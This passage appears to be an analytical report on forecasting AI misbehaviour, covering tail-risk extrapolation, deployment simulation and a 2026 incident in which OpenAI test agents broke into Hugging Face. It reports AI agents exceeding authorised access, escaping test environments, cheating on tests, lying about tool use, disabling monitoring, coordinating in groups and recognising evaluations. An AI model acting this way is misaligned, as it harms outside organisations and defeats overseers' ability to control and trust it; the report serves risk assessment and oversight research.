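Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value often falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability, which is their forecast.

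As an invented example, suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. About one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest, which gives the first two rows of the table. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

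| Number of queries | Highest expected score | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

If the tester sent each of the 1,000 queries once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at all would be only about 1 in 6,000. If users then sent 100,000 similar queries, the chance of at least one case would be about 10%, assuming the line holds. Most of this 10% comes from queries other than the worst one, so a model can be fairly likely to misbehave at least once even if no single query is likely to cause it.

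The forecast depends heavily on a few test results. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the same two positions would give a forecast of 1 in 370 for 100,000 queries instead of 1 in 60. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate were the extrapolations?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers measured how likely four versions of Claude were to give a particular harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce that answer.

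The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large errors were about tiny probabilities, and a developer may not care whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

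Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability did better. They were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, compared with 2,000 or more for the baseline.

The probability of one particular answer is only a proxy, because a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled each query at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

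All these tests assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning that users send the same kinds of query as the test contains, in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both sets in the same way. They didn't test attackers who change their approach after a refusal. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

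### When the test misses a rare kind of query

Even a random sample from the right distribution can be misleading. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split 2,300 messages into 250 for the test and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60 on their risk scale.

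One explanation is that a small test can miss an entire kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, but a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A forecast based on a line fitted to the other queries doesn't account for these, so it will be too low. It will also be too low if the highest scores curve upwards instead of following a straight line.

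Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly forecast the highest scores in a large set of tasks from a small subset, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they allow only adjustments that lower a task's risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The gain was much smaller on the toxic messages. The method also requires a training set that contains the rare kinds of query, which a developer may not have thought of.

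### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched direct sampling's estimates of elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. The original's probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give about 100 harmful answers, while the original would probably give none.

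Testing a model only once per request can make it look much safer than it is. When one version of Meta's Llama model gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording mattered too. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewordings to accurately predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, so if they split them individually, as their description suggests, nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a request that also appeared in the 30%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested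 it only on single questions to open models that do not reason before answering.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only models' replies to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long ones. They started with randomly generated prompts, kept those with the most extreme replies, generated variations and repeated the process. Keeping the top tenth of prompts at each of three rounds, for example, would leave prompts that represent the most extreme 0.1%.

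Eshra and colleagues' estimates varied considerably with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. A rare-event method can measure a very small probability accurately and still give the wrong rate if users don't write prompts like those in the test.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, uses real conversations to avoid this problem. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of user messages from conversations with an older model, along with everything before each one. They delete the older model's reply and have the new model write one. Another model grades the new replies, and the share it flags for a behaviour is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

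Of the 1.3 million conversations in the study, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. The 20 behaviours were either disallowed content, such as hateful or violent replies, or misaligned actions, such as making up facts. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively, but finalised those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production data.

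Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In one set of tests for scheming, a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

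In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Rate after release |
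|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. But it forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, which also tripled. Across all 20 behaviours, the nine largest errors were underestimates. A developer who used these forecasts to decide whether a model was safe enough to release would have been too optimistic about the behaviours with the largest errors.

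Some of the forecasts were based on very few cases. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 in a replay of about 200,000 conversations means two or three flagged replies.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates, but it didn't, because the software that generated the replies differed from the software that ChatGPT uses. Without this difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, so the next release should show whether the errors have shrunk. The same model's rates can also vary from week to week, often by more than they change from one model to the next, which limits how accurate any single forecast can be.

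### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

In OpenAI's most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, the company's existing test. The 13 cases cover disallowed content in three releases, and only behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Across both disallowed content and misaligned actions, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes that large.

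Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. The test found no unsafe replies on extremism from any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, or therefore which predictions deserve more confidence.

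Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts of how often each behaviour would occur with those from two baselines. One baseline used the previous model's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4, and the other converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates using data from earlier releases. The researchers registered their forecasts in advance but revised them after improving the simulation, and later corrected mistakes in the analysis. The table shows how many behaviours the simulation forecast more accurately than each baseline, with the p-value for its average advantage in brackets.

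| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It beat Challenging Prompts in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and do not count this as confirmation. OpenAI could have used only the 6 March forecasts when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and those did not clearly beat either baseline. To their credit, the researchers published all three versions, including corrections that weakened their case.

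A forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. The main reason to run a simulation is to detect large changes, so the result for those 11 is more encouraging than the overall average, but 11 behaviours from a single release are not much evidence.

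The simulation can also reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running an automated search through a simulated release of that model. This is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed.

### Public conversations and agents

Outsiders cannot repeat these tests on OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of three models. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll's factor of 3.6 covers two more models but only the misaligned actions. Using the WildChat conversations, Williams and colleagues also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more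 often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

An outside auditor usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal, for example, that the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This could mean that everyday misbehaviour is a good guide to more dangerous behaviour, or only that both methods measure the same common faults. The second explanation would hold if Petri's overall score depends mostly on ordinary failures, such as making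 things up, which Sheahan and Carroll say is possible.

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the result of each action. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to some network services.

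The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4-based judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. When the simulation used the extra information, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that information, the figure was 11.6%.

A simulation that looks real may still give the wrong rates. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is better evidence than a realistic appearance. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after deployment. The simulated results are likely to be less realistic when a new model does something the old one never tried,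 because the original conversation is then of little help.

### From misbehaviour to severe incidents

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that it does not replace red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or separate work on rare, severe risks. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. At a billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times a day.

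Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skewed sample, as Angell and colleagues do with their unsafe models. Developers could also measure elicitation probabilities in replayed conversations and extrapolate from the highest ones. This would let them estimate rarer behaviour from realistic queries, although the forecast could still be too low if the sample missed a rare kind of query.

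Old conversations are a poor guide to a determined attacker, however many are collected. People wrote those messages in response to an older model, while someone who wants dangerous help from the new one will try different wordings until one works. Angell and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. OpenAI also left out several groups that could easily include an attacker, such as business users, people whose programs connect directly to its models, and anyone who had not allowed the company to use their data.

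The main tests also grade only the next reply. Agents can cause harm that builds up over many actions that each look harmless, or that arises through contact between agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and replaying one model's next reply would not reproduce that exchange.

Even with a perfect forecast of how often a model will misbehave, an analyst would still need a structured risk model to estimate the chance of a severe incident, because some bad replies can do far more harm than others. Calculator hacking tripled with GPT-5.4, but it is hard to see how that could have hurt many people. A single reply that gave a capable attacker a missing piece of information could do more harm than all 35 cases per 100,000.

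The grading is another weakness. An OpenAI model labels both the simulated and the real replies, so errors in its labels can cancel out. If it misses half the cases of deception in both sets, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true figure, and the forecast will look accurate. False alarms are also a problem when behaviours are this rare. The grader found signs that GPT-5.4 suspected a test in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, and one false alarm per 100,000 would account for nearly half of that. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated the graders, but only OpenAI can check their labels on its private conversations. No other developer appears to have published a comparable test of its own forecasts.

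## How well do AI developers and the organisations exposed judge their own risk?

Developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release largely by testing what it can do. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems, and these incidents allow a rough check of how well the two companies had judged their own risk.

### Capability thresholds and verbal ratings

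OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

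The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models Sol, Terra and Luna, show how the sorting works. The table compares the best score of the three models with the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Most of these levels are set at the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
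|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated them as High. This process resembles a screening instrument, but the rule is not entirely fixed. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and describes the High rating as a precaution. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation.

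Neither level gives the probability of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High rating also has no date by which it could be checked. Ziosi and colleagues draw on an international safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The thresholds cover severity but not probability, so a year without a disaster would neither support nor contradict them.

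Outsiders can check a narrower kind of forecast, in which a developer predicts how it will rate its own models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was preparing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. About two months later, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and rated ChatGPT Agent High the following month. Both warnings were right, but OpenAI could see the models it was training, and it chose their ratings.

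Anthropic also describes some risks in words, such as "very low" and "low". To score such a rating, one needs to know the event, the period and roughly what probability the word stands for. If a developer calls 20 independent risks "very low" and means 1% a year each, there is an 18% chance that at least one happens within a year. If it means 0.1%, the chance is 2%, so a single event would be much more surprising. A change from "very low" to "low" would show that the developer thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

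### What OpenAI published just before the attack

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 report on 9 July 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to the report, Sol and Terra could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but in tests they could not complete an attack on a hardened target on their own. OpenAI later concluded in its account of the incident that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

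The two statements are compatible, mainly because they concern different models. An unnamed research model about the same size as Sol did most of the attacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Sol agents also took part, and one repeated a break-in method that another agent had found, but that is far less than planning and completing the attack alone. A rating of Sol can therefore be correct even though the research model was more dangerous.

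The agents also worked as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with each other joined the attack, and that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A test of one agent at a time would miss what the agents could do as a group.

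Even when agents don't cooperate, a rare escape becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows, just as a rare chatbot reply becomes more likely with more conversations. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so an escape too rare to appear in a small test could still happen. Once one agent shares a way out, the others can use it without having to find it themselves.

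Even for a single model, a few failed tests are weak evidence that it lacks a capability. The security company Irregular ran nine of its hardest challenges on Sol, which solved none. By the method behind the rule of three, this result is consistent with Sol being able to solve up to 28% of such challenges. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and when it announced Sol, it wrote that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

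The report's predictions about behaviour were more accurate. OpenAI predicted from simulated coding tasks by its own staff that Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling a monitoring system or getting around security controls. When staff started using Sol, the increase was about as large as predicted, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. It could not properly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real rates because it had since changed the simulation too much.

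An outside tester had also seen something similar on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. While attempting one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI included this in the report, so readers could have learned that an agent given an impossible task might act outside its test environment, but not how likely it was to harm another company.

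### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent on an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
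| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
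| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI says the agents first gained administrator access on 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack, rather than in May as ABP Live had reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

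Each company first detected the activity in its own systems. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about its own infrastructure, and its staff found evidence of the damage to Hugging Face only later. A developer that counts only the incidents it detects may therefore underestimate how often its models harm others.

The decision of 27 June is the nearest thing to a failed forecast in this record. The staff who let the test continue presumably thought serious harm unlikely, although they did not publish a probability. Their decision may have been understandable at the time, for example if 200 similar alerts had led to nothing. To judge it fairly, an outsider would need to know how many such alerts there had been.

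### Wrong probabilities or missing scenarios?

A single breach can't show that a low probability was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If OpenAI had given such a breach a 1% chance in 2026 and a critic had given it 20%, the breach would still favour the critic's estimate by 20 to 1.

More breaches would be stronger evidence. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Suppose there are five leading developers, each with a 1% chance a year of such a breach. If the risks are independent, the chance that two or more developers have a breach in the same year is only 1 in 1,000. If each has a 20% chance, it is 26%. Developers test similar models in similar ways, so the risks are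 probably not independent. That makes the evidence weaker than these figures suggest, but a figure as low as 1% is still hard to defend.

The system cards give no comparable figure, and they mostly rate a different kind of event. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model has three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets an attack spread by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. In all three, the model helps a human attacker, such as a criminal group or a state. In the July incident, there was no human attacker, and the agents were only trying to pass a test.

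OpenAI had thought of part of this scenario. Its 2025 framework mentions models that get around sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring, but treats this mainly as a threat to the company's ability to track other risks. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned High models before large-scale internal use, but this requirement may not have applied because only a few staff used the research model. The 1975 reactor study had a similar omission, since it included small leaks but not the misleading instruments later seen at Three Mile Island.

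The missing scenario is the more important failure, because adjusting a probability cannot correct it. A developer could have perfectly estimated the risk of criminals misusing its model and still have overlooked the risk of testing it. OpenAI has since broadened its view. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) points to growing risks from AI systems, citing the July attack and early evidence about the company's next model, Astra. Earlier in August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. This means that doubt about a model now leads to a stricter rating, although "cannot rule out" is not a probability either.

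OpenAI also had data that would have helped it see where the danger was greatest. Before July, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. OpenAI calculated the 93% only afterwards, but it could have listed the unsolved tasks beforehand and watched the agents working on them more closely.

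### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did act on a later warning. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

Nobody can check whether this warning was accurate, because OpenAI did not release the model publicly. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up income because of its own tests, which is evidence that the tests are not only for show.

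If developers release only the models that pass a safety test, outsiders can learn how often passing models cause harm, but not how often failing ones would have. Suppose a developer tests 50 models and withholds five. Even if none of the 45 released models causes a severe incident, the test might have prevented five severe incidents or none. The developer could partly check this by continuing to use the withheld models internally under strict controls and counting how often they exceed their permissions. This would measure their misbehaviour, but not the harm it would have caused outside the company.

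### Why insiders may judge well or badly

Insiders have information that nobody else has. An OpenAI team saw relevant behaviour about six weeks before the attack, while Hugging Face could not have known that the tests were taking place. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that complicated forms of cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An outsider who saw only the finished model would have missed these trends.

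However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring method using what it learned from the attack, and a trend is easier to find when one knows what to look for. The better test is whether the improved monitor gives a useful warning before the next incident.

The main argument against trusting insiders is that they have a reason to underestimate risk, since a high estimate can delay a product and help competitors. The July attack is only weak evidence of this bias, because the research model was not for sale and poor communication explains much of what happened in May. But stopping a test can delay or lose its results, and the staff who advised against stopping on 27 June worked for the company that wanted those results.

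Familiarity can have a similar effect without any wish to mislead. OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and testing. Staff who have seen hundreds of harmless shortcuts may regard the next one as routine, much as NASA's managers came to accept damage to the O-rings. A company's official risk estimate can also be worse than that of its best-informed employees. There was such a gap between NASA's managers and engineers, and at OpenAI one team knew of the message board while the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its importance.

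Separate safeguards can also make a developer too confident in its tests. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. They were off during the tests so that the models' full abilities could be measured. A developer that assesses only the finished product, with all its guardrails, will underestimate the risk before release.

### Outside checks

Several outside groups test models before release, but they depend on the developer for access. METR had examined GPT-5.6 Sol and found so much cheating that it did not consider its usual measure of the model's abilities reliable. This was a useful warning about Sol, but, again, a different model did most of the damage.

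The investigation after the attack shows the limits of a short visit. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. The agreed period began on 26 June, which excluded the warning signs in May, and OpenAI's own response was also out of scope. The investigators could establish much about what the agents did, but not why the company had failed to stop them.

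METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted in the report. The investigators also disclosed their concern that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

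METR itself wants more thorough inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The inquiries could take weeks or months.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei proposed this in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. In May, an evaluator with access to several OpenAI teams might have passed on what one of them had seen. Whether that would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on the evaluator's powers. An evaluator who can only advise may be unable to stop the test, and one who works alongside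 the staff for years may also come to see cheating as routine.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes automating part of this work. A government agency or other outside body would build several forecasting systems from different AI models and let them read every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current plans continue. If the estimated probability passed a set limit, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. Development would resume after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

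Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting site. One example is whether an incident involving biology and AI will kill at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. For the incident to count, access to the model must be a necessary or substantial cause. This question specifies an event, a period and a cause, which the High and Critical ratings lack.

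The forecasting systems would first have to show that they can accurately forecast more frequent events, including security incidents short of disaster. The July attack would have been a suitable case, because the systems could have read about the agents' behaviour in May and June. But someone would also have had to ask whether agents might attack another company during a test. Access to records helps more with answering such a question than with ensuring that someone asks it. A practical remedy is to add a broad question about any unauthorised access to an outside organisation, whatever the cause.

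Choosing the limit is also difficult. Abaluck suggests that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require action, and leaves the exact limits to further work. One option is to use the highest of the separate risks as the headline figure. If there were ten independent risks of 3% each, that figure would be 3%, too low to trigger action under a 10% limit, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be 26%.

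Developers might respond by recording less, or a model might hide information from the forecasting systems. Abaluck proposes audits, severe penalties for concealment, and using forecasting systems from different sources without telling developers which ones. In June 2026 Abaluck still considered the best models less accurate than superforecasters, and wanted to use human forecasts as well until the models were as accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the models probably matched superforecasters, but it used public questions, so the finding does not show how well a model would use a developer's private records. Forecasts that triggered pauses would also be as hard to score as the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra.

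### How well do exposed organisations judge their risk?

No study appears to have compared exposed organisations', workers' or users' estimates of their own AI risk with what later happened to them. The public's median forecast of 35% for the 50-death question concerns the whole world, not the respondents' own risk. Women's predictions of partner violence show that people at risk can forecast well, but those women knew the men they were assessing.

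Hugging Face knew its own systems and found the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but it could not have known that another company was running thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, or that those agents would target its site. Its later account, as Fortune (2026) describes it, covers what the agents did. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on the account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The account is useful for preventing another attack, but it was written after the incident and so is not a forecast.

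A full estimate would combine what the developer and the exposed organisation know. Suppose OpenAI estimated a 5% chance that its agents would escape and target a particular company within a year, and the company estimated a 40% chance that its defences would fail if they did. The chance of a breach would then be 2%. The company might put the first probability near zero if it knew nothing about the tests, and OpenAI could only guess the second if it knew nothing about the company's defences.

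Companies could start collecting the missing evidence now. If 500 of them each recorded its estimate of the probability of a serious intrusion by an AI agent in the next 12 months, and the true average was 2%, about ten would suffer one. That is too few to rank the companies by forecasting skill, but enough to tell whether an average forecast of 0.2% had been far too low.

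## When is a small gain in accuracy worth acting on?

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI agent to handle its appointments. For $20,000 a year, a security company offers to monitor the agent and stop any serious intrusion, which would otherwise cost the hospital $1 million. The offer is worth taking if the chance of an intrusion that year is above 2%. In general, if p is the probability of a loss L, a precaution that costs C and prevents the loss is worth taking when

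pL > C, or p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule. If the precaution prevents only half of such losses, the probability has to be twice as high to justify it, or 4% in this example.

A more accurate forecast is valuable only if it can change the decision. The hospital should buy the monitoring whether the chance of an intrusion is 4% or 40%, so it has no reason to pay an expert to find out which. An expert who could tell 1% from 3% would be useful, because that difference could change the decision. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would meet the expert panel's threshold, so applying the rule to the panel's figure of about 4% a year also requires an estimate of the loss.

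### Net benefit in 1,000 cases

Comparing two forecasting methods means weighing the events each one catches against its false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use such agents and that 20 of them will have a serious intrusion this year. A screening instrument with 75% sensitivity and specificity flags 15 of those 20 and 245 of the other 980. The hospitals' own judgement, at 70% for both, flags 14 of the 20 and 294 of the others. These figures are invented, but a small gap is plausible, since checklists for partner violence were at best slightly better than women's own ratings.

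A correct flag saves L − C and a false alarm costs C. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight of a false alarm, which is t/(1 − t) if t stands for C/L. Net benefit, a measure that medical statisticians use, is then

events caught − false alarms × t/(1 − t).

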